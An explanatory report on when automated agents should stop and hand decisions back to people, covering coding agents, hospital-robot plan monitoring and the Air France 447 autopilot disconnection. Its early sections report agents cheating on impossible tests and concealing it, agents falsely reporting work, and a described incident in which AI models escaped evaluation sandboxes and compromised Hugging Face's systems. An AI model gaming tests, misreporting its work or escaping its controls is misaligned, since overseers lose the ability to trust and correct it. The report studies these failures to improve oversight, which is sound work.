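The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same runs of the same model. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without any data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a clearer way to report a blocked task might change the measurement too. A programmer who accepts every passing test is in effect using the method in the last row of the table.

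### Asking before guessing

Many tasks are possible but leave out something the agent needs to know. A good question at the start can prevent a failure that the agent would otherwise have to report at the end. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues studied this in *Ambig-SWE* (2025), using 500 bug reports from SWE-bench. They had a language model shorten each report and remove much of the detail. A second model played the user and answered the agent's questions using only the full report and the locations of the files to change.

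When the agents had to ask the user questions, success rates rose significantly for all six models, by up to 74% over working from the short report alone. But even a helpful user didn't make up for everything the report had left out. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, DeepSeek-V2 reached 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

The agents had more trouble noticing that something was missing. In another experiment, they received either the full or the short report and could choose whether to ask. They almost never asked unless the prompt encouraged them to. The table shows some of the results for different degrees of encouragement.

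| Model and encouragement | Asked about a complete report | Failed to ask about an incomplete one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, strong | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 0% | 100% |

Half of the reports in this experiment were incomplete. If only 1 in 10 were incomplete in an ordinary project, then over 100 tasks Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement would ask questions on about 8 of the 10 incomplete reports and 3 of the 90 complete ones. Sonnet 3.5 would ask questions on about 9 incomplete reports and 32 complete ones, so most of its interruptions would be unnecessary. Encouragement made Sonnet 4 better at telling the two kinds of report apart, but it made Sonnet 3.5 ask more often about both.

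The number of questions matters to the operator too. When required to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six per task and Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a user might not know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes training agents to ask better questions, with the aim of reducing this burden on users.

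These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the simulated user was probably more patient than a real one. The shortened reports also lacked the error messages and code fragments that people tend to include even in vague requests, so their gaps should have been easier to notice than those in real requests.

### How often Claude Code asks in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude Code asked users for clarification with how often users interrupted it, across 500,000 interactive sessions. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to CFA UK's summary of the study. Cosmic, a software company, gives the figures as 16.4% of turns with a question and 7.1% with an interruption.

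Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for a sample of stops and interruptions.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
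| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About one stop in eight was a request for access, the kind of stop closest to Matter's missing package. These requests show that agents in ordinary use sometimes ask for what they lack, but they don't show how often agents carry on without asking. Some of the users' interruptions to supply missing context might have been unnecessary if the agent had asked for it.

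Users seemed to change how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% among newer users to over 40% among experienced ones, while interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Users who work this way depend more on the agent to signal problems, since they may not see the action that went wrong.

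The study doesn't establish that Claude Code asks at the right moments. Anthropic says some of the questions may be unnecessary and product features may affect how often the agent asks. It is also reporting on its own product and used its own model as the classifier.

### What training rewards

Developers train coding agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success. If the reward is 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise, an honest stop on an impossible task earns 0. Cheating earns 1 whenever nobody detects it. Let d be the probability of detection, c the penalty for a detected cheat and R the reward for an honest stop. Stopping earns more on average when

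R > (1 − d) − dc.

Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors, which caught between 42% and 65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. With no penalty for detected cheating, the reward R would have to exceed 0.35 with the best monitor and 0.58 with the worst. If a detected cheat loses 1 point, any positive R is enough with the best monitor, but R must exceed 0.16 with the worst.

OpenAI adopted this idea after a serious incident. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped the controls that isolated them during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gomez reports that some of the evaluation tasks were impossible as configured and that the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects. In its review, OpenAI named "difficult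 tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns and proposed automatic graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Gomez also cites an OpenAI analysis which found that probing of the infrastructure increased and earned rewards during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

Relying only on penalties for cheating is risky, because an agent can avoid them either by not cheating or by hiding it better. METR warns that if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. Rewarding agents for stopping lets training reinforce another behaviour, but they still have an incentive to hide cheating.

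### Would agents give up too early?

If developers reward every stop, agents could learn to abandon work they might have finished. With R = 0.58, an agent that expects to solve a possible task half the time would earn more by stopping. The grader should therefore pay only for stops on tasks that really are impossible. Suppose the agent puts the probability that a task is impossible at b, and its chance of solving it if it is possible at p. Stopping then earns bR on average and honest work earns (1 − b)p, so stopping is better when

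b > p / (p + R).

With p = 0.5 and R = 0.6, the agent should stop if b is above about 45%. At p = 0.9, the threshold rises to 60%. The rule depends on how accurately the agent forecasts its own success. The grader also needs tasks already known to be possible or impossible, and could use deliberately broken ones such as those in *ImpossibleBench*.

There is little evidence so far that giving agents an exit makes them quit. In Matter's trials, every run on a solvable control project succeeded and no agent filed a report, although a single project is an easy test. Gomez found that agents solved 50.6% of problems with neither the tool nor the policy and 52.5% with both, though a loss of up to 5 percentage points can't be ruled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported most often, in 53% of runs with both, and its success rate did not change significantly. Its runs with a report were longer than those without,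 which is hard to explain if it was reporting to avoid work.

Needless questions are a better-documented problem, as the results for Sonnet 3.5 and Llama show. A programmer who leaves an agent working overnight could return to find that it stopped after four minutes to ask a question that the project's documentation answers. If a question can wait, the agent could save it for the morning and continue with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

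### What a stop report should contain

A programmer reading the report has to understand in a few minutes what the agent may have spent an hour discovering. If the task requires a package on a company server that the agent can't reach, a useful report might contain the following.

| Part of the report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| What the agent tried | The install script and the company's package server, with the commands and error messages |
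| What blocks the task | The package exists only on the company server, which the agent's machine can't reach |
| What the agent changed | It installed two public packages and edited no project files |
| What the operator must decide | Grant access, supply the package, or accept a set-up in which some tests can't run |

The list of attempts lets the programmer repeat them and keeps her from suggesting something that has already failed. Gomez cites research which found that developers most valued bug reports that gave the steps to reproduce a problem, the difference between expected and observed behaviour, and a specific diagnosis. Agents can provide such a diagnosis. In Gomez's experiment, 153 of the 154 reports they filed named the actual defect. Another model that read the agents' reasoning for signs of a problem identified the right defect in 86% of the cases it flagged.

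Agents should be required to report what they changed, because they may not volunteer it. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never mentioned it in their visible text during the task. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on what they had changed, why, and what the user should know, the models disclosed the cheating in every run where it occurred, including Haiku's. The question invited disclosure, and an agent under pressure to please someone might disclose less, but asking takes almost no effort.

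An agent's report can also be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents claimed actions they never performed, claimed success they had not achieved or overstated how much they had completed. It adds that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds. The program that runs the agent should therefore attach its own record of the commands, results and changed files, so the programmer can check the report against it.

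An agent should begin its report with the decision it needs from a person and any assumption behind it. Gomez notes that some agents in the Hugging Face incident already had the correct answer to their task. They continued the intrusion for days because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. If they had stopped and stated that belief, a person could have corrected it with one reply.

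## Robots that check whether an earlier plan still holds

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident acted on a belief that was wrong from the start. A plan can also fail because a belief that was right at first has since become false. Suppose a hospital robot leaves a ward at 14:00 to fetch four boxes of supplies and has to be back by 14:20. Storeroom A is three minutes away, and loading there takes two minutes per box. Storeroom B is six minutes away, and loading takes one minute per box. The round trip, including loading, would take 14 minutes for A and 16 for B, so the robot's planner chooses A. A cleaning crew then closes the corridor to A.

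For n boxes, the two trips take 6 + 2n and 12 + n minutes. The table compares the closed corridor with other changes that could happen just before the robot leaves.

| Change | Trip to A | Trip to B | Effect on the plan to use A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The corridor to A closes | impossible | 16 min | The robot can't carry it out |
| The order rises to eight boxes | 22 min | 20 min | The robot can carry it out but returns too late |
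| The order rises to seven boxes | 20 min | 19 min | It works, but B is now quicker |
| A shortcut to B saves two minutes each way | 14 min | 12 min | It works, but B is now quicker |
| The order rises to five boxes | 16 min | 17 min | None |
| A lift in another building fails | 14 min | 16 min | None |

The closed corridor is the easiest of these to notice, because a barrier would stop the robot. With eight boxes, no step fails, but the robot loads everything at A and returns two minutes late. If B has become quicker, the robot still returns on time, and nobody learns that it could have been faster. The operator needs to know about a closed corridor or a late delivery if the robot can't solve the problem itself, but she would rarely want a call about saving one minute.

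### Recording the reasons for a choice

A robot can't keep checking every fact about a hospital. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) proposed in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* that a planner should record the facts that influenced its decisions and watch only those. In the example, the robot would watch the size of the order, the state of the corridors and the driving times, but not the lift in the other building.

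The planner also monitors the facts that led it to reject other plans. In one of the paper's examples, a planner would prefer to land a helicopter in Washington but chooses Pittsburgh because of the weather. It monitors the weather in both cities, since fog in Pittsburgh would rule out the current plan and clear skies in Washington would make the rejected one available again. A monitor that covered only the chosen plan would miss the change in Washington, just as it would miss the shortcut to storeroom B.

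When one of these facts changes, the program can suggest adding to the plan, cutting part of it or switching to an alternative. If the ward orders a fifth box, the robot has to add it to the plan. If a colleague has already brought one of the four boxes, the robot can cut that box from the plan. If the corridor to A closes, the robot can switch to the plan that uses B.

Veloso and colleagues tested the idea on artificial planning problems with up to 30 steps. When they made a shorter solution available partway through, the planner with monitors switched to it and finished sooner, though it saved less time if the change came late. In another test, they removed a condition that the planner could not restore, and the planner without monitors produced a faulty plan. All these changes happened during planning, not while a robot was carrying out the plan. The researchers had not yet worked out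 how the planner should decide whether to respond to a change.

### Checking whether a plan is still the best

In *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, Fritz and McIlraith (2007) studied changes that occur after a plan has started. They call a plan valid if the robot can carry out every remaining step and reach the goal by doing so. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan is better.

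To check validity, the planner works backwards from the goal, a method called regression. To be back by 14:20, the robot must leave storeroom A by 14:17. With four boxes, it must start loading by 14:09, so it must leave the ward by 14:06. The planner stores a condition like this with each step. Before loading, the robot needs to check only that the time is no later than 14:09, that the order hasn't grown and that the corridor back is open. Planning programs have used stored conditions like these since 1972.

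Fritz and McIlraith's addition was to store a cost formula for each alternative as well. If the order changes, the program puts the new number of boxes into 6 + 2n and 12 + n. Storeroom A remains at least as quick as long as

6 + 2n ≤ 12 + n,

which means n ≤ 6. If a change affects a fact that appears in none of the stored formulas or conditions, the program has nothing to recalculate. It also keeps alternatives that were impossible at first, in case they become possible.

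The program was tested on 2,574 cases in which an agent had to buy goods at several markets. In each case, one fact changed after the planner had finished, such as a number that rose or fell by up to half. The program confirmed that the plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases and found it invalid in 105. In the other 684, an alternative seemed better, but planning again from scratch showed the original plan was still the best in 340. Checking was on average 209 times as fast as replanning, and it was slower in only eight cases.

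If the planner's model is correct, the check doesn't miss a better plan, but it can raise false alarms because an alternative may seem better only because the planner hasn't worked it out to the end. Of the 789 plans the program rejected, 340 (43%) were still the best available. A false alarm does little harm if the program replans before it contacts anyone.

The condition about the model matters because an outdated model can lead the program to confirm a slower plan. Suppose storeroom A introduces a new procedure that makes loading take three minutes per box, and nobody updates the planner. The trip to A now takes 18 minutes and the trip to B still takes 16. The program would confirm the plan to use A because its formula still gives 14 minutes for that trip.

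### Checking what the robot's software takes for granted

Assumption-alignment tracking can detect errors like the outdated loading time. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) describes how designers list the assumptions behind each of the robot's programs and write a checker for each assumption. A checker is a small test that returns true or false at every moment.

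A simulated robot had to find its way through a maze to a charger using an overhead camera. One program made a map from the camera's images, another planned a path, and a third controlled the wheels. The mapping program assumed that the images were up to date and that nothing except the robot was blue. The path planner assumed that nothing but the robot moved, and the wheel controller assumed that the robot would go straight when told to.

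A violated assumption doesn't always make the robot fail, so the system uses past runs to estimate how much it matters. It first calculates how long the rest of the trip would take under normal conditions, in seconds:

4 × (number of path segments) + 1.2 × (path length ÷ assumed top speed).

The 4 in the formula allows for the time the robot needs to turn towards each new segment. For a path with five segments and a length of 100 metres, at an assumed 5 metres per second, the formula gives 20 + 24 = 44 seconds. The system then finds the 15 past situations with the most similar violations and compares the actual times of those runs with the formula's predictions. If the runs typically took 1.5 times as long as predicted, the system should predict 66 seconds for a robot at the start of its trip. This exceeds the 60-second limit in the first maze, so the system should predict that the robot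 will fail there.

Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes. The more violations the checkers found per unit of time, the longer the robot took, with strong correlations of between 0.78 and 0.89. The researchers disturbed the camera with noise or distortion and the wheels with a wrong speed or a pull to one side. This test favoured the method because they had written a checker for each of these problems. The results therefore show that violations of listed assumptions predict delays, but not how the method would cope with a problem missing from the list.

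In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2023), Cao, Gautam and colleagues extended the work to a real robot that arranged blocks on a table, and to conditions that changed mid-task. They report accurate predictions, but acknowledge that the time engineers spent on the checkers could have gone into making the robot better at its job.

### A new forecast after a surprise

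A robot can also notice that something is wrong without a list of possible causes. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), a simulator ran the task ten times before the robot started. These runs gave a forecast of success and a range of expected positions for each second. During the task, the program compared the robot's real position with this range. If the difference was surprising enough, the simulator ran again from the current position and produced a new forecast.

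The program measures surprise with an index, which is the probability of an observation more extreme than the one it received. An index near 0 means the observation was very surprising. Suppose the simulator predicts that the robot will be 10 metres along a corridor, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 9 metres, the index is about 0.32. At 8 metres, it is just under 0.05, which would trigger a new forecast if the threshold were 0.05.

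The forecast is a confidence score that depends on how far the simulated runs beat or miss a time limit. Let U be the average number of seconds by which runs beat the limit, counting late runs as zero, and let L be the average by which they miss it, counting early runs as zero. The paper prints the score as

1 / (1 + e^(−U/L)).

This can't be the formula the robot used, because U/L is never negative and the score could never fall below 0.5. The robot sometimes reported "very bad confidence", which requires a score below 0.25. The paper says that the statistic ranges from minus to plus infinity, which fits the logarithm of U/L. With the logarithm, the score becomes

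U / (U + L).

If seven of ten simulated runs finish in 50 seconds and three in 80, with a limit of 60, then U = 7 and L = 6, which gives a score of 0.54. The robot would report this as "fair" confidence, although 70% of the runs finished on time, so an operator should not read the score as a probability of success. A few very late runs lower the score, which may be useful to her if a long delay is much worse than a short one.

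In tests with a real robot, the index averaged 0.91 when the simulator included the sandbags on the robot's path and 0.60 when it left them out. The average fell to 0.26 when a cardboard box unexpectedly blocked the way. Each average covers 20 runs, and simulated runs ranked the three conditions in the same order. A higher threshold made the forecasts more accurate because the program updated them more often, but this took more computing time. A designer could set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to data from ordinary runs.

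The index took 0.003 seconds to calculate, but a new forecast took about 46 seconds, which is a long time in a task that should take the robot a minute of driving. A robot that has stopped in front of an emergency exit should report the surprise at once and send the forecast when it is ready.

A surprise can also mean that a task has become easier. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that, in simulated deliveries, an earlier version of the method could detect when a task became easier as well as when it became harder. When the task became easier, the operator could leave more of the work to the robot.

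Gautam and colleagues' system forecasts the completion time, so Conlon and colleagues are unfair to argue that tracking assumptions gives only a snapshot of the robot's condition and doesn't predict whether a problem will affect the outcome. Assumption-alignment tracking needs past runs with similar problems to make its forecast, while a simulator can calculate the effect of an obstacle that the robot has never met. But the simulator needs an accurate description of the obstacle. In the experiments, the cardboard box carried a printed tag that identified it to the robot. Without a tag, a robot might not be able to distinguish the box from a concrete block of the same size, and it can easily drive over only the box.

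### How people use the forecasts

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed also studied how people respond to such reports. In their online study, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), the robot ran 100 simulations of each task in advance. Some participants then saw a sentence above the map, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." The confidence rating had five levels, from very bad to very good.

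According to Conlon and colleagues' later summary, reports before a task helped people better choose when to rely on the robot, and a related study found that performance and trust improved. The better choices are the most relevant result for handing decisions back to people. More trust is useful only if the robot deserves it, and an honest report of very bad confidence should make people rely on the robot less.

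There is less evidence about reports that change during a task. Conlon and colleagues ran ten demonstrations in which a box blocked the robot's path. The robot reported "very bad confidence", the supervisor steered it around the box, and it then reported "very good confidence" and finished alone. Conlon played the supervisor, so the demonstrations show that the parts of the system work together, but not that an ordinary operator would benefit. They left a full study with participants to future work. A useful study would give the supervisors other work at the same time, because an operator already watching the robot would not need a report to see it stop in front of the box.

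### What to tell the operator

Telling the operator that the plan has failed helps little unless she knows what she can still change. In the hospital example, suppose the corridor was open when the robot left but closes at 14:07, while the robot is loading at storeroom A. It will finish loading at 14:11. A detour back to the ward takes five minutes instead of three and crosses the emergency department, where the robot needs permission to drive. A useful message might contain the following.

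| Part of the message | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Which assumption failed | The corridor from storeroom A to the ward closed at 14:07. The cleaning crew expects to reopen it at 14:12. |
| Which steps it affects | Only the return trip. Loading can continue. |
| What the robot has done that nobody can undo | It has taken a chilled box out of the refrigerator, and staff must use the contents today. |
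| How long the robot can keep to the old plan | It can wait at the storeroom until 14:15. After that, even the detour would be too slow. |
| What the operator must decide | Whether to allow the detour |

The message has to include the time 14:15 because the detour takes five minutes and the deadline is 14:20, so the operator must decide by then. If the message left this out, she might stop the robot at 14:07 and lose four minutes of loading that she needs under either plan. The message also has to mention the chilled box. If she thought the robot was still empty, she might cancel the trip and send another robot to storeroom B, and the contents of the box could go to waste.

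The expected reopening time may change the decision. If the corridor reopens at 14:12, the robot can wait one minute and be back at 14:15, a minute earlier than by the detour. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* makes the same point with a traffic jam on a road that a driver won't reach for several hours. A program that abandons the plan at once may give up the best route because of a problem that will clear before the driver gets there. But waiting also reduces the options. It would be sensible for the robot to tell the operator about the closure at 14:07, keep loading, and ask for her decision by 14:11, when the two routes first require different actions.

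If the robot doesn't need permission for the detour, it can take the other route and record the change in its log without handing the decision back. In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, Wilkins, Lee and Berry sort the alerts that a plan monitor might send to people who remain responsible for a team. They want the monitor to support effective and timely decisions. By that standard, a message about a detour the robot can take by itself would only interrupt the operator.

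A checker can supply more of the message than a surprise index can. It tests one particular assumption, so its result identifies what went wrong. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) uses checkers for this purpose. A low surprise index shows only that the robot isn't where it should be. Neither method records which actions are irreversible, so designers would have to mark those in the plan.

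### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The main objection to tracking assumptions is that nobody can list them all. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, argue that a sophisticated system performing complex tasks in the real world may rest on an enormous number of assumptions, and that designers will usually find it hard to identify and check every one. Even in a simulated maze, Gautam and colleagues found it too difficult to write a checker for one assumption they had identified, that the camera was in the expected place and pointed down.

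Israelsen and Ahmed propose that a robot should also assess its own decision-making process, including how well its model of the world fits what it observes. The surprise index measures that fit for the robot's position. Sandbags, a weak battery or a loose wheel would each slow the robot and lower the index, even if no designer had thought of the cause.

However, the designer still has to choose what to measure. If the patient who needs the supplies moves to another ward, the hospital robot will be exactly where the simulator predicted for the whole trip but will deliver the boxes to the wrong place. The index also reacts late. It falls only once the robot is driving over the sandbags, whereas a door sensor could report a closed corridor before the robot leaves.

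Designers should therefore write explicit checkers first for the assumptions whose failure would cause serious problems if discovered late, such as those behind a step that nobody can undo. The surprise index takes little computation, so the robot can run it all the time to catch some failures of the other assumptions. If the index falls and no checker reports a violation, the robot should tell the operator that the cause is unknown. Engineers can then look for the missing assumption and add it to the list.

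*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment that estimates whether the robot's forecast is correct. This could warn an operator not to rely on a confident forecast. But it can reveal an unlisted problem only if the problem leaves a trace in the data the second assessment uses, and the patient's move would leave none in the robot's position or speed.

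The assumptions behind a plan are harder to list when the planner is a language-model agent. A coding agent might read a configuration file at the start of a task and rely on it three hours later, after a colleague has changed it. A planner like Fritz and McIlraith's can calculate which facts its choice depends on, because it has a formula for each alternative. A language model has no such formulas, and its written reasoning may leave out a fact that influenced it. The program that runs the agent could instead record the version of every file the agent reads and check for changes later. Many of those files won't have influenced the plan, so an alarm for each change would overwhelm the programmer. The program could check only just before an action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting data or releasing software to customers, and have the agent reread the changed files before it asks anyone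 for help.

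## The autopilot hand-back on Air France flight 447

An airliner can't stop and wait for a person to take over, as a hospital robot can when it finds a corridor closed. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot disconnected, probably because ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. Within a minute the Airbus A330 began to stall, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

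In its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents, reconstructs the flight from its recorders, which lay on the seabed for almost two years.

### Detecting the bad airspeeds

An A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. At high altitude, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than its heater can clear them. This lowers the measured pressure, and so the calculated speed. In BEA's example, an aeroplane flying at 272 knots would display a speed of 97 knots. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

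The flight control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. If the readings are 275, 272 and 97 knots, the median is 272 and the blocked probe does no harm. If ice blocks two probes and the readings are 272, 97 and 95, the median is 97. The median is reliable only when most of the probes are working, and ice can block all three within seconds because they pass through the same cloud. The computers therefore also check whether the median drops by more than 30 knots in one second.

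On flight 447, two of the three speed readings dropped between 2:10:03 and 2:10:05 (UTC). By 2:10:05 the autopilot had disconnected, and the flight controls had changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Alternate law has only a stall warning. The switch also changed how the aeroplane responded to the stick. Forward and backward movements worked much as before, but sideways movements now controlled the surfaces on the wings directly, so the pilot had to correct any roll himself.

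The computers correctly detected within about two seconds that the airspeed readings were unreliable. The captain was on his rest break, and the two copilots had to take over with no advance warning.

| Time | Aeroplane | Crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the aeroplane rolls to the right. | The copilot in the right seat takes control and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. | |
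| 2:10:16 | | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | The left airspeed display is correct again after 29 seconds. It shows 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before. | |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. | The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots. | He continues to pull the nose up. |
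| 2:11:42 | Within seconds the speeds become invalid and the warning stops. The aeroplane is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. | The captain returns. |
| About 2:12:17 | The speeds become valid and the warning sounds again. | The pilot flying lowers the nose. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings stop at impact. | |

### An alarm without a diagnosis

The crew first noticed that the autopilot had disconnected, because its alarm was much more prominent than a change in the speed display. They then looked for an explanation on the central warning screen, as they had been trained to do. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. It did not show that the computers had rejected the airspeeds, although the check that caused the change of law was designed specifically to detect blocked probes.

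The screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum. BEA thinks this could have led a crew without reliable speed readings to assume that the main danger was flying too fast, and so to raise the nose.

Air France's emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed required the pilots to switch off the remaining automatic functions and set a known pitch (the angle of the nose above the horizon) and thrust, which keep the aeroplane safe without a speed reading. Neither copilot called for it. Both had practised the problem in a simulator within the previous six months, but in that exercise the speeds disagreed and no messages appeared. On flight 447 the messages kept changing, and the copilot who wasn't flying spent time reading them out while the aeroplane climbed. A message such as "airspeeds unreliable, hold 5° nose up" would have connected the failure with the procedure.

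The displays also gave misleading guidance. The flight director, a pair of green crossbars that show the pilot how to steer, disappeared when the computers lost valid speeds. Unlike the autopilot, it came back by itself whenever two speeds agreed. Before the failure, it had been set to hold the cruising altitude. When it returned at 2:10:26, its target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and from 2:10:42 the target was 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot called out the change. Because of the climb target, the bars directed the pilot to raise the nose slightly just as the stall warning began.

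### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. In alternate law, a synthetic voice calls "stall, stall" when the highest valid reading from three angle sensors passes a threshold. The threshold is lower at higher Mach numbers (speeds relative to the speed of sound). At Mach 0.8, an aeroplane's angle of attack in normal cruise is only about 1.5 degrees below the threshold.

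Bad speed data silenced the stall warning in two ways. In the first, the pilot's nose-up movement triggered the warning just after the autopilot disconnected, but the three Mach readings then probably dropped together. That would have switched the warning program to its threshold for slow flight, an angle of attack of about 10 degrees, which the aeroplane had not reached. According to BEA's reconstruction, the warning should have continued until about 2:10:15 and sounded again from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19. The crew heard two fragments totalling little more than a second.

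The second way was part of the design. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid and the warning can't sound. The designers did this because the angle sensors need enough airflow to work, and they wanted to prevent false alarms. But flight 447 was falling with its nose up, so the air met the forward-facing probes at a steep angle and the measured speeds became far too low, even though the aeroplane's downward speed alone was about 99 knots.

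The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, when the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees. It started again ten times before the impact. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the angle readings could become valid and set off the warning. When he raised the nose, the readings became invalid and the warning stopped. BEA found that he responded to the warning at least twice by raising the nose. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended the stall.

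A warning system should distinguish "no valid data" from "no danger", as this comparison shows.

| Angle readings | Stall warning on flight 447 | A clearer design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid and safe | Silent | Silent |
| Valid and too high | "Stall, stall" | "Stall, stall" |
| Invalid, after safe readings | Silent | A visible message that the stall warning is unavailable |
| Invalid, after a stall warning | Silent | The warning continues, with a message that the angle is now unknown |

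With the design in the last row, only a valid safe reading would end the warning. After flight 447's warning first stopped, every valid angle was at least 35 degrees, so the warning would have kept sounding until impact. The crew would also have needed a way to mute the sound, in case the sensors had failed permanently after a brief warning.

A continuous stall warning might not have saved the aeroplane. The crew had not responded correctly to the first 54 seconds of the warning, and BEA considers that by the time it became intermittent, it was doubtless too late to recover. A continuous warning might have helped the captain most, since he returned to the cockpit while the warning was starting and stopping, and he did not identify the stall either.

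### Crew, training and cockpit design

To assess whether another crew would have reacted in the same way, BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or closely related A340s had shown unreliable speeds in cruise. None of those crews appears to have applied the emergency procedure. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and crews tended to regard it as false. BEA therefore considers that other crews could also have ignored the first brief warning on flight 447. It calls the pilots' surprise when the autopilot disconnected a normal reaction.

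Startle can explain why the pilot's first movements were abrupt and too large, but his continued pulling up of the nose is harder to explain. BEA offers several possibilities, including that he was concentrating on the roll, or that he was carrying out his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. He may also have thought that the aeroplane was flying too fast. An arrow on his speed display predicts the speed ten seconds ahead, and around the time of the continuous stall warning it showed an acceleration, partly because the thawing probe's reading had jumped back up. He may have mistaken the shaking that accompanies a stall for another sign of high speed.

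Cockpit noise made the stall warning easier to miss. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning. BEA cites studies in which people under a heavy workload disregarded sounds that conflicted with what they saw.

The copilots had trained for stalls at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning. They had never had adequate practice in flying by hand at high altitude, a different problem from Bainbridge's concern that supervisors lose skills they no longer use. They also worked together poorly. The captain had not named his deputy in front of both of them, and the less experienced copilot was flying. Neither could easily see how the other was moving his stick. At 2:11:37 the more experienced copilot took control, and his colleague took it back almost at once without saying so.

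The BEA made 41 recommendations, on subjects including training, simulators, cockpit design, certification and the oversight of airlines. It questioned whether the flight director should reappear automatically. It also saw a need for a visual stall signal and thought a stall warning that always operates might help. It thought that showing pilots the angle of attack would probably help them understand the warning.

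Airlines, Airbus and regulators had responded to earlier icing incidents mainly by trying to prevent blockages, for instance by replacing certain probes. They relied on the emergency procedure to deal with the remaining risk and overlooked that crews weren't using it. After the crash, Air France changed its maintenance, equipment and crew training. The European regulator, EASA, acted on certification and began work on new rules.

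BEA does not apportion blame, but French courts have had to decide whether Air France and Airbus were criminally liable. A lower court acquitted them in 2023 because it found no proof that their mistakes had caused the crash. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that an appeals court reversed this in May 2026. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

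### Immediate or gradual hand-back

An automated car may give its driver a few seconds to take over. An aeroplane could similarly raise the alarm at once but hold its wings level, its pitch steady and its thrust at a safe setting while the crew worked out what was wrong. This would not require airspeed readings, because the A330 measures pitch and roll with inertial sensors that don't depend on the airspeed probes.

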